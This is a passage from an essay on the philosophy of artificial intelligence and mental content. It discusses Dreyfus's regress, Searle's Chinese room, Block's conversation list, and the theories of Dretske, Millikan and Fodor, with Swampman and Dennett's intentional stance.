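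The regress also affects the recognition of single objects. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98*, a set of class notes on Dreyfus's work, attributes a version of this argument to Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants might mention leaves, bark, green and oval, and each of these would need its own rule. To apply the plant rule at all, a person must eventually reach things they recognise without a rule, and they might recognise plants that way too.

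Philosophers had long known a way to stop such a regress. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart trace it to the rationalist view that complex concepts must break down into ultimate simple elements, which Leibniz imagined as an alphabet of human thoughts. Similarly, a computer's circuits carry out its most basic instructions without consulting further instructions, and a camera can register brightness without a theory of brightness. No actual program therefore searches forever for the next rule.

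The regress argument is better understood as a dilemma about where the program stops. If it stops at a feature that it always treats as having the same significance, it will go wrong whenever the context changes what that feature signifies, as in the doorbell example. If it stops at a feature whose significance varies, something has to take account of the variation. Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the dilemma by building "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they decided beforehand which few features could matter. Dreyfus complained that nobody had managed to extend these programs to ordinary life.

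### Skill and learned weights

People do cope with changing contexts, so something must stop the regress in them. Dreyfus's answer was skill. In a 1998 lecture, he described a novice driver who changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, following a strict rule about a feature anyone can observe. A more experienced driver has learnt to hear when the engine is straining, which is harder to define, and changes up then, but treats this advice as having exceptions.

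Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that experience changes how situations look to a learner, rather than adding to a stored list of facts. Someone who has lived in a city for years sees a particular corner as the way home, without having to see a neutral corner first and then look up its significance. If a response turns out badly, the learner comes to distinguish situations more finely and responds differently next time.

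This may sound like a description of human experience that no machine could match, but learned weights can stop the regress in much the same way. Suppose a machine has to predict whether people are about to sing. Let *c*, *k* and *d* each be 1 if there are candles, a cake or a dark street outside, and 0 otherwise. After some training the machine computes

expectation of singing = *c* × (4*k* − 3*d*)

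Candles with a cake give 4, while candles with a dark street give −3. A party during a power cut gives 1, a weak expectation of singing. The numbers 4 and 3 came from adjustments after earlier mistakes. Candles therefore count for or against singing depending on what else is present. The machine computes the whole formula every time instead of first classifying the situation and then looking up a matching rule, so it doesn't need a further rule about when to apply the formula.

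The formula is a rule in the sense that it correctly describes what the machine does, but a formula also describes a planet's orbit, and the planet moves without using it. Dreyfus's regress arises only for a system that has to find a rule and judge that it applies, and a trained system needn't do either. Dreyfus (1991) distinguishes two early schools of artificial intelligence. One took problem solving as its model and used logic, and the other took learning as its model and used statistics. The regress is a much more serious problem for the logical school.

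Learning doesn't guarantee that the regress stops in the right place. The formula has no term for a smoke alarm, so the machine would keep predicting singing even if an alarm went off and the guests ran out. A larger system could learn from many more cues but might still miss those its training had never made relevant. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) applies Dreyfus's objection to *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the brain continually predicts its sensory inputs. Reynolds argues that some aspects of the frame problem seem more acute for these theories.

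Dreyfus accepted that the brain receives energy from the world and processes it according to its present state, which earlier energy has helped to produce, so he did not dispute that a brain is history-determined. He objected to the further idea that a mind receives neutral facts and adds significance to them by rule. He suggested that creatures with bodies respond to physical energy in a way that lets them encounter a world already organised by their needs, interests and abilities. A machine might conceivably do this too, but Dreyfus thought it would have to be very different from Minsky's.

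### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) was willing to suppose that a program had solved every problem of relevance. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* begins with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer sensibly when asked whether he ate the hamburger, even though the story left this out, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

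Searle argued against "strong AI", his name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

He imagines himself in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for connecting it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the English rules a "program" and the characters he hands back "answers".

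With practice, Searle gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and answers those as anyone would. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he does everything that a computer running the program would do, so Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

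The room has memory, because Searle's answer to a question also depends on the script and the story. The same question can get a different answer after a different story. Adding a record of every exchange since the experiment began wouldn't help Searle understand Chinese, because the record would consist of more characters that he couldn't read.

Searle's general argument concerns *syntax*, the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and *semantics*, what symbols mean. It goes roughly like this:

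1. A program consists only of syntax.
2. A mind has contents, such as the thought that the hamburger was burnt.
3. Syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle calls the third step a simple logical truth. But logic seems to guarantee only that syntax and semantics are different, and one thing can guarantee another even if they differ. For example, having three equal sides is a different property from having three equal angles, but any triangle with one has the other. So the third step needs support from the story of the room, and most of the debate has been about whether the story provides it.

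Searle accepted that machines can think. He thought that people are such machines, and that another machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. In his view, a program doesn't supply these powers, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He compared understanding with photosynthesis and the production of milk, which depend on particular biochemical processes. But he didn't identify the causal powers that thinking requires, so his position gives little help in deciding whether an unfamiliar machine has them.

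### Six replies to Searle

Searle had heard the *systems reply* at Berkeley. On this view, the man in the room is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

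This answer assumes that if something in the man understood Chinese, the man would too, which isn't obvious. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console may freeze while the laptop keeps working, even though everything in the console is in the laptop. Similarly, a system inside the man might have states that he lacks. Searle's stronger point is that nobody has given an independent reason to think this system understands anything. The part of him that handles English connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, but the part that handles Chinese only connects squiggles with other squiggles. Searle added that if information going in and out is enough for understanding, his stomach may understand things too.

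The *robot reply*, from Yale, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see, walk about and hammer nails. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He also observed that anyone who gives this reply tacitly concedes that thinking isn't only manipulating symbols, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world.

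The concession matters for the claim that a system that only responds to its inputs has no access to meaning. Defenders of the robot reply can agree that a program confined to its symbols means nothing by them, but hold that the right connections to the world would give those symbols meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to something partly because of how that thing has affected the word's use. Defenders of the systems reply needn't accept any of these claims.

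Searle discussed four other replies as well, and they differ on the same point.

| Reply | What its defenders think would understand Chinese | Do they grant that an isolated symbol system lacks meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | the man, the rules and the papers together | No |
| Robot | a robot whose camera and limbs connect its program to the world | Yes, at least tacitly |
| Brain simulator | a program that copies the nerve-cell firings of a Chinese speaker | No, but they want a different program |
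| Combination | a robot that has such a program and behaves exactly like a person | Not necessarily, since they rely on all the features together |
| Other minds | anything that passes the behavioural tests we use for people | No |
| Many mansions | a future device with whatever causal processes understanding requires | They grant, for the sake of argument, that a program alone isn't enough |

To answer the brain simulator reply, Searle replaced the characters with a vast arrangement of water pipes, with each connection corresponding to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man in the room opens and closes valves according to his English instructions, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. In response to the combination reply, he agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot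 it described with a mind, but thought that we would stop once we learnt that a formal program explained its behaviour.

### Rapaport's reply that semantics is syntax

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport rejected the third step of Searle's argument. His article "Semantics as Syntax", in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), defends the view, which he had held since 1988, that the right kind of purely syntactic symbol manipulation is enough for understanding a language.

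Rapaport defines syntax broadly, as the study of the properties of the members of a single system and the relations among them. Semantics then concerns the relations between two systems, one that needs interpreting and another that provides the interpretation. For English, these might be a set of words and a set of things. But the things also have properties and relations to one another, so by this definition they have their own syntax.

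The next step is to combine the two systems. Suppose a robot has one internal state for the word "hamburger" and another that its camera produces whenever a hamburger is in view. The link between these states is semantic if we treat the robot's words and the states its camera produces as separate systems, but syntactic if we treat them as parts of one larger system inside the robot, because the link is then a relation among members of that system.

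An example in his article helps his case. He introduces arbitrary marks and rules for manipulating them. One rule allows anyone who has *F*₃(*A*, *B*) and *A* to write down *B*. *F*₃ behaves like "if ... then" in logic. If someone used *F*₃ in accordance with all such rules, it would be hard to say what more they had to learn about its meaning. So for some words, relations among symbols may be almost enough for meaning.

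The word "hamburger" is a harder case. No pattern of relations among marks seems to make one of them refer to hamburgers rather than, say, bicycles that happen to fit the same pattern. In the robot, the camera's past exposure to hamburgers rules out bicycles, but Searle's opponent is then relying on the world as well as the marks. Rapaport's broad definition of syntax allows for this, since he holds that even the world has a syntax, but it also makes his conclusion a weaker objection to Searle. Someone could accept that semantics is syntax in this sense and still deny that a program isolated from the world means anything.

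### Block's list of conversations

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the result depends on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning people's remarks into questions. It also stored some remarks to bring up later. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

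To be fair to behavioural tests, Block considered a version without a judge, which defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

The machine contains a list of every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. A very large team of programmers has compiled the list, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say in each case. When someone types a sentence, *A*, the machine finds the conversations that begin with *A*, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, *B*. When the person replies with *C*, the machine finds the conversations that begin with *A*, *B* and *C*, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. The machine can continue like this for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

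Block's machine bases its reply to "And the other one?" on everything that either party has typed so far, so it meets Descartes's demand for words that suit whatever anyone says. It is an extreme case of a history-determined system, because its state is the complete record of the conversation. A person who hears "What is seven plus five?" can usually give the same answer whether the conversation has been about fishing or tax, but the machine needs a separate entry for the question after each possible conversation about either subject.

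Its size follows from simple arithmetic. If there are 10,000 words to choose from, there are 10,000², or 10⁸, strings of two words. For a conversation of 1,000 words the number is

10,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰⁰

This is the number of strings before the programmers remove the senseless ones. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For the number of sensible strings, Block considers an estimate that starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of those make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are still 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

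The programmers could save space by arranging the list as a branching tree with only one reply to each remark. If each party contributes 500 of the 1,000 words, only the interrogator's words create new branches, and the 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings fall to about 10²⁰⁰⁰. Nobody could build this machine either, but Block replied that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the capacity to respond sensibly, even a machine nobody could build would count as intelligent if it had that capacity.

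### What follows if the list isn't intelligent

If the list behaves, and would behave, just as an intelligent person does but is still not intelligent, then behaviour alone can't determine whether something is intelligent, and how it produces the behaviour must matter. Block called this view *psychologism*. On this view, a complete account of how outputs depend on input histories can't settle whether a system is intelligent, since the same account could fit both Aunt Bertha and the list.

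This counts against behavioural definitions of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out every mechanism. Block imagined meeting Martians who trade with us and make films we enjoy, and then discovering that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claimed only that at least one kind of internal process, the kind in the list, doesn't produce intelligence. He held that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents did much to produce it.

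Behavioural tests can still be useful as evidence. No list of this size could exist, so a machine that converses sensibly for an hour on any subject must be doing something else. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an explosive growth in searching, and Dennett suggested adding this requirement to the behavioural definition. Block replied that anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion, because it concerns what happens inside the system.

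Block's argument still depends on the judgement that the list is unintelligent, and philosophers have disputed both that judgement and what explains it. Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he was right, Block hadn't found a difference in intelligence without a difference in behaviour, and his argument doesn't show that judging intelligence requires looking at internal processes.

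A bolder opponent could say that the list is intelligent, and seems stupid only because we picture something like a filing cabinet. Nobody has any experience of a list with 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ entries, so our intuitions about one may be unreliable. The philosopher William Lycan raised a similar doubt about another of Block's examples, a robot controlled by an army of people. A person shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside someone's brain might find it absurd that the molecules bouncing around them had anything to do with an experience, even though they do.

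Block accepted that Lycan's example changes people's intuitions. He thought the list was different because the source of the intuition is clear: the machine only finds a match and reads out the next line, and its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until someone notices. But Block didn't think the machine's lack of intelligence depended on this borrowing. If the list had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, the machine's processing would be just as elementary and it would be just as unintelligent.

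Block suggested that the list lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which might involve applying abstract principles to new problems, but he admitted that he couldn't say much more. He thought that some systems that manipulate symbols could be intelligent, even if little people inside them did the manipulating, as long as the causal relations among their internal states were sufficiently like those in a mind. Searle meant his water pipes to rule this out, since they have the same formal arrangement as a brain but, he thought, no understanding.

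## How an internal state could have meaning and guide action (1971 to 1988)

If Block and Searle were right, a system needs more than a memory to mean something. Between 1971 and 1988, four American philosophers tried to say what else it needs. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked at how an internal state arose. Jerry Fodor looked at which properties of things a creature can respond to, and Daniel Dennett at whether people can predict a system by attributing beliefs to it. All four thought that a physical mechanism could have beliefs, so each had to reject some step of the argument against input-driven systems.

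A belief can be false and still be about something, which is hard to explain in physical terms. A footprint that wasn't made by a bear is the print of something else, not a false bear print. A belief's content also seems to affect what a person does. Dretske pointed out that a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't help break it. If beliefs move bodies only in this way, then nobody acts because of what they believe.

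### Dretske's bird

Dretske set out his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). It starts with *indication*, the relation between a natural sign and what it is a sign of. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, defines it by a probability. Given fixed background conditions, a state C indicates a condition F when

P(F | C) = 1

In most neighbourhoods a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but not where animals regularly lean on the buttons. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. Indication therefore requires no mind, and one sign can indicate many things.

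Indication can't be mistaken, because C indicates F only if F is there. To allow for error, Dretske added the idea of a function. A fuel gauge that is stuck at "full" when the tank is empty is wrong because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is, and it has that function even when it fails to perform it. On his definition, C *represents* F when C has the function of indicating F. A manufacturer gives the gauge its function, so Dretske had to explain how an internal state could acquire one without a manufacturer.

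Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, had already looked to learning for an answer. The later book has an example that Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, discuss in detail. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed plants they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. In Dretske's terms, this is what happens:

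1. The sight of a monarch produces a state C in the bird. C indicates that a monarch is present (F).
2. At first C does nothing to stop the bird from attacking.
3. The bird eats a monarch and finds it disgusting.
4. From then on, C causes the bird to turn away (M).
5. C came to cause M because C indicated F, so C now has the function of indicating F.

Suppose the bird then sees a viceroy, a different butterfly that looks very like a monarch but tastes fine. C occurs, and the bird turns away from a good meal. C has failed at what learning gave it the function of doing, so the bird has misrepresented the viceroy as a monarch. (In 1991 the biologists David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported that viceroys taste bad too, but any harmless mimic would do for the example.)

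There are now two ways to explain why the bird turned away. A physiologist could follow the signals from its eyes to its wings and say what set off the movement. Dretske called this the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is what made the bird respond to C by turning away, rather than by attacking or doing nothing. Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, and the strip completes a circuit to the motor. But that doesn't explain why the friend connected a thermostat to his garage door. Perhaps he wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

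Dretske held that when we explain what people do by their beliefs, we are giving structuring causes, so biology can explain every movement of the bird's wings without replacing psychological explanations. He made the same point about computers in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

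Like the bird, an ordinary thermostat has an internal part that controls what it does because of what that part indicates. Its strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heater, and it has this control because its curvature indicates the temperature. But that explanation depends on the beliefs and desires of an engineer, who noticed what the strip indicates, wanted a warm house and connected the wires. The strip's meaning is derived from them, as a railway timetable's meaning is derived from the people who use it. In the bird, C came to control M through C's own record of occurring with foul-tasting butterflies, without anyone connecting the two, so Dretske thought the meaning belonged to the bird.

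### Meaning from past inputs

Dretske's account reverses the argument against input-driven systems, because it holds that the bird's state gets its meaning from the inputs the bird has received. The bird sees the same orange-and-black wings before and after it eats its first monarch, but that meal changes how it responds to them. The past supplies the context that the present input lacks, and what C indicated explains what the bird now does.

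Dretske's account requires a particular kind of history. The bedside lamp's state also depends on its past, but no state of the lamp ever gained control of the bulb because of what it indicated. The account therefore explains how the lamp differs from the boy who winks, and it rightly makes the difference one of significance. But it doesn't separate machines from animals, because a machine that learnt which of its own states to act on might meet the same condition as the bird. Philosophers later asked whether trained neural networks meet it.

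Dretske didn't extend the account to reflexes. A moth may have an internal state that indicates bats and makes it dive. He thought the moth's genes explain why this state causes a dive, and that what the state has indicated during the moth's lifetime plays no part.

Lockery and Stich checked whether nervous systems contain anything like Dretske's C and M, and found a good match in the sea slug *Aplysia*. A touch on its siphon, a fleshy spout, makes the slug pull in its gill. Experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory nerve cells with a shock to the tail. The gill response to that cell grew stronger, but the response to another siphon cell, which they had not paired with shocks, did not. The experimenters traced the change to the connection between the sensory cell and the cell that moves the gill. Each sensory cell indicates touch on a particular patch of skin,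 so which connection grew stronger depended on what the cell indicated. Conditioning strengthened an existing connection instead of building a new one, but Dretske's account requires only that what C indicates helps to explain why that connection changed rather than another.

### Which butterfly?

It is less clear that the bird's state is about monarchs. Suppose that of every hundred butterflies that produce C, 80 are foul-tasting monarchs, 5 are monarchs that happen to have stored no poison, and 15 are viceroys. Then

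- P(foul-tasting monarch | C) = 0.80
- P(monarch | C) = 0.85
- P(monarch or viceroy | C) = 1

On the strict definition, C indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. If that is also what C represents, the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy. If indication needs only a strong correlation, C may indicate all three conditions, and the notion of function has to determine which of them C represents.

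Dretske held that C represents the condition that explains why C came to cause M. Lockery and Stich reply that this condition must be the presence of foul-tasting monarchs, since only they taught the bird anything. They think this gives the wrong result in similar cases. Suppose a rat sometimes, but not always, gets food for pressing a lever when a light flashes. By the same reasoning, its internal state would represent only the flashes that come with food. It seems more natural to say that the rat has learnt about the light, which would explain why it keeps pressing when no food comes. But if C represents everything that triggers it, C can never be wrong.

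Stich (1990) adds in *Building Belief* that there may be no fact about what C indicates. He imagines a species of bird that lives right across an American state, with many viceroys at one end and none at the other. C indicates monarchs at the end without viceroys, and indicates that one or the other is present where both butterflies are common. Viceroys gradually become rarer between the two ends, and there seems to be no principled place to draw a line. When a bird in the middle avoids a very rare viceroy, it may be mistaking it for a monarch or correctly recognising it as one of the two butterflies.

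In another of Stich's examples, a dog, Fido, hides in the basement when he hears his owner, Clyde, fumbling with the door lock. Clyde fumbles with the lock only when he is drunk, which is also when he beats Fido. Fido's state could represent the sound, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's bad mood, or the fact that Fido will get a beating unless he hides.

Human beliefs are more exact than this. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske described something useful for explaining animals but a poor model of human belief. His account may still be enough to answer the claim that an input-driven system can't mean anything at all, since none of the candidates for what Fido's state means concerns, for example, tax returns. However, a defender of that claim can fairly reply that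 until we know what would make C false, we haven't shown that the bird can fail by a standard of its own.

### Millikan's account and the frog

In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in ways that point towards a better theory. Millikan had already abandoned correlation in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where she made content depend on what a signal's users do with it.

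David Papineau explains Ruth Millikan's view in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys climb trees when they hear a leopard alarm, and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The caller is the signal's *producer* and the listeners are its *consumers*. Climbing a tree helps a monkey survive if there is a leopard nearby, so the leopard alarm is true if there is one nearby. In general, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for its consumers to do their job in the way that led natural selection to preserve them.

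A signal can therefore mean something even when it is usually wrong. Suppose nine out of ten leopard alarms are false, climbing a tree lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and ignoring a real leopard lowers it by 100. Ignoring an alarm lowers fitness by 0.1 × 100 = 10 units on average, while obeying it lowers fitness by 1, so selection will favour monkeys that climb. The probability of a leopard given the alarm is only 0.1, so the call doesn't indicate a leopard in Dretske's sense, but on Millikan's account it still means "leopard".

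Producer and consumer can also be parts of the same animal, as when a frog's eyes produce a signal and its tongue and stomach use it. The theory covers learning as well as instinct, because animals inherit ways of learning that evolved by natural selection, and states that arise through learning can also have functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in all theories of this family the content of mental representations depends at least partly on functions.

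The frog became the standard test of these theories. It flicks its tongue at small dark things that move past, including flies and lead pellets thrown by an experimenter. Philosophers have disagreed about what the signal that triggers this movement means, and therefore about when the frog is mistaken. For example, a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken if the signal means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

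| If the signal means | When a pellet passes | When an edible beetle passes |
|---|---|---|
| small dark moving thing | true | true |
| fly | false | false |
| food | false | true |

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's internal state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing." If all the small dark moving things in the frog's ancestral pond were flies, the frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at small dark moving things, so they left the same number of offspring under either description. He returned to the frog in *Fodor Against Darwinism*, where he opposed reducing intentionality to selection.

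Millikan replies that the signal's meaning depends on what its consumers, the parts of the frog that use it, needed to do their jobs. The tongue did its job when it delivered something nourishing to the stomach, which gained nothing from the food's being dark. The signal therefore means food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. But a frog finds food by responding to small dark moving things, which also helps explain why its ancestors survived. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that the signal means small dark moving things, because those are what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to.

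Millikan's choice of the consumers seems reasonable, but it isn't obvious that the biology requires it. Her account handles failure better. A frog that lives on pellets will starve however we translate its signal into English and whether or not anybody is watching, whereas the broken lamp was worse off only in relation to what a person wanted from it. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a later blog post, shows that philosophers disagree about the whole project. Three of them, all connected with Rutgers University, told its author that theories like these had failed, but he thought they had made important progress.

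### Whether the meaning does any work

If a surgeon gave a bird that has never encountered a butterfly the same connection between C and M that the experienced bird has, both birds would turn away from the next monarch. The same nerve impulses would explain both movements. C has a meaning in the experienced bird and perhaps none in the other, but this seems to make no difference to what either bird does.

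Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, illustrates this worry with a forged banknote. A shopkeeper accepts a genuine twenty-dollar note because of how it looks and would accept a good forgery for the same reason, so its being genuine seems to play no part in the sale. Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) had given the worry a strong basis by defending the view that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations, much as the man in the Chinese room has access only to the shapes of characters. If that is right, it is hard to see how a representation's relation to leopards or butterflies could affect anything.

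Dretske agreed that a state's meaning doesn't explain why it had its effect on a particular occasion, because a physically identical state without the meaning would have had the same effect. But he thought meaning can explain why states of that kind have that kind of effect in this animal. Meaning therefore matters to behaviour, which for Dretske is the whole process of an internal state C causing a movement M, not just the movement. In Lalor's illustration, one woman runs from a charging rhinoceros and another runs a hundred-yard dash at the Olympics. Their legs may move in exactly the same way, but they are doing different things.

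Many critics thought this missed the point. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes them as wanting to know how content plays a part in each particular movement, not only why one type of state causes one type of movement. Ludwig objects that on Dretske's account the meaning comes too late to explain even why the type of state causes the type of movement. C comes to cause M because it indicates monarchs, and only then acquires the function of indicating them, which gives it its meaning. By then C already causes M, so the meaning can't be why it does. One might reply that the meaning points to the past indication, which does explain why C causes M. But Ludwig wonders why we shouldn't then just mention the past indication.

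I think this objection succeeds against Dretske's exact wording, but it's still important that the facts that gave C its meaning also shaped the behaviour, even if the meaning itself didn't come first. If the butterflies that went with C had tasted good, C wouldn't now make the bird turn away, whereas the glass would still have broken if the soprano's word had meant something else.

Lalor also discusses a defence that the philosopher Colin Allen gave in 1995. A forged banknote works as well as a genuine one, but only because most notes are genuine. If the police stopped catching forgers, shopkeepers might stop accepting notes. In the same way, a state without meaning might have its effects only because enough other states of its kind have meaning. Lalor thinks both men concede too much. He imagines a man called Thrifty Theo who wants charcoal briquettes but couldn't recognise one. Theo finds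 a dealer in the telephone directory and relies on the dealer's word. His movements make sense as a way of getting briquettes because of the directory and the dealer as well as his brain. On this view, the power of a belief depends partly on things outside the head.

Ludwig's other main objection is that a belief isn't tied to one movement, as the example of the rain and the umbrella showed. Dretske explains why C causes M, but the same belief may cause something different on another occasion. Tolman's late-fed rats raise a similar difficulty, since they seem to have learnt the maze before that knowledge much affected where they turned. A defender could say that learning gives a state a role in combination with other states rather than a single output. Ludwig replies that simple reward then no longer explains how the state gets its role. This is a serious gap, because intentional action usually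 depends on such combinations.

### Swampman

If the past gives states their meaning, something without a past should have no meaningful states. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise the friends because Swampman had never met them, and he didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

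Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Dan Ryder informally surveyed colleagues who wanted a scientific account of the mind, and reports in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* that Swampman was their main reason for rejecting theories like Millikan's. Ludwig uses a less dramatic version against Dretske. If you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still say you had just opened a window because you wanted fresh air.

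Swampman is also awkward for the idea that a state keeps whatever matters from a history. Davidson and his duplicate would respond in the same way to any future inputs, so by Myhill and Nerode's test they are in the same state. If their thoughts nevertheless differ, meaning depends on something in the past that makes no difference to their future behavior. This is an extreme form of the earlier worry about causal relevance.

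Millikan accepts the consequence. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she quotes Davidson's story and adds an accidental duplicate of her own. She and several others reply that their theory is about what representations are in real organisms, and that an impossible-seeming coincidence doesn't test it. In the same way, a chemist who says that water is H₂O needn't worry about a fictional liquid that looks like water. But real animals can raise a similar question. If a mutation gives one frog a useful new signal in its brain, selection hasn't yet had time to favour that signal. On Millikan's account, the signal may therefore have no content in that frog, though the same signal will have content in the frog's distant descendants.

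The problem would be shorter-lived on Dretske's account, because Swampman can learn. After he had eaten a few bad oysters, for example, some of his states would come to control his behaviour because of what they indicated.

Fodor preferred a theory that doesn't depend on history. In 1987 he proposed that a mental symbol means *horse*, even if a cow on a dark night sometimes sets it off, because the error depends on the correct use. Cows set it off only because horses do, but horses would still set it off if cows didn't. On this theory, Swampman may have thoughts from the start, because their meaning depends on how he would now respond to horses and cows. But it is hard to explain why the dependence runs one way without already assuming that the symbol means *horse*.

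Replies to the argument against input-driven systems therefore differ on whether Swampman has thoughts. If he has none, meaning requires the right history, and a machine would need one too. Otherwise, his present organisation is enough, and the origin of a machine's states is no reason to deny that they have meaning.

### Fodor's crumpled shirt

Dretske's account attributes "proto-beliefs" even to sea slugs. Some philosophers feared that any theory that explains people's behavior by their representations would end up attributing representations to everything. Fodor tried to avoid this conclusion in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), whose title refers to a type of single-celled organism.

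Fodor's test depends on which properties a system responds to. Some properties, such as temperature and chemical concentration, appear in laws of nature, and he called these *nomic*. A thermostat and a paramecium that swims away from heat both respond to a nomic property. A law can connect the temperature directly to what each one does, so Fodor saw no need to say that either represents anything.

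By contrast, there are no laws of nature about crumpled shirts as such. They may be silk or nylon, white or striped, and lying on a chair or stuffed in a bag. Whether something is a shirt also depends partly on what people made it for, so an equally crumpled tablecloth isn't one. Yet a person can pick out a crumpled shirt and decide to iron it. According to Fodor, her senses register nomic properties, such as patterns of light, and she uses what she knows about shirts and creases to infer what she is looking at. She responds to its being a crumpled shirt because she represents it as one.

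Defenders of the argument against input-driven systems started from a similar observation, but concluded that a mechanism couldn't respond to significance. Fodor concluded that a mechanism that responds to significance must contain representations and make inferences from them, and he believed a computer could do both. On his view, the argument holds for paramecia and thermostats, but its defenders wrongly assumed that every mechanism is like them.

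The test is hard to apply. A laundry robot might reliably sort crumpled shirts by detecting edges, collars and shadows. An engineer could explain each of its movements by the nomic properties its camera detected, without mentioning shirts. But if Fodor is right about how people recognise shirts, each step of that process could be explained in the same way. A painted board in the shape of a shirt might fool the robot, but a good enough fake would fool a person too.

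Fodor's test may also be circular. Before we can say that a dog responds to a shirt's being a shirt, and not just to its smell, we need to know whether the dog represents it as a shirt. But the test was meant to establish whether the dog has representations in the first place. Fodor probably identified a real difference between paramecia and people, but his test is less useful for anything in between.

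### Dennett and the thermostat

Dennett first gave his answer in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers someone playing chess against a computer. To predict the computer's next move, the player could in principle study the physics of its circuits, which Dennett called taking the *physical stance*. She could instead read the program and assume that the machine is working properly, which is the *design stance*. Usually, though, she would ask what a player who knows the position and wants to win would do. This is the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

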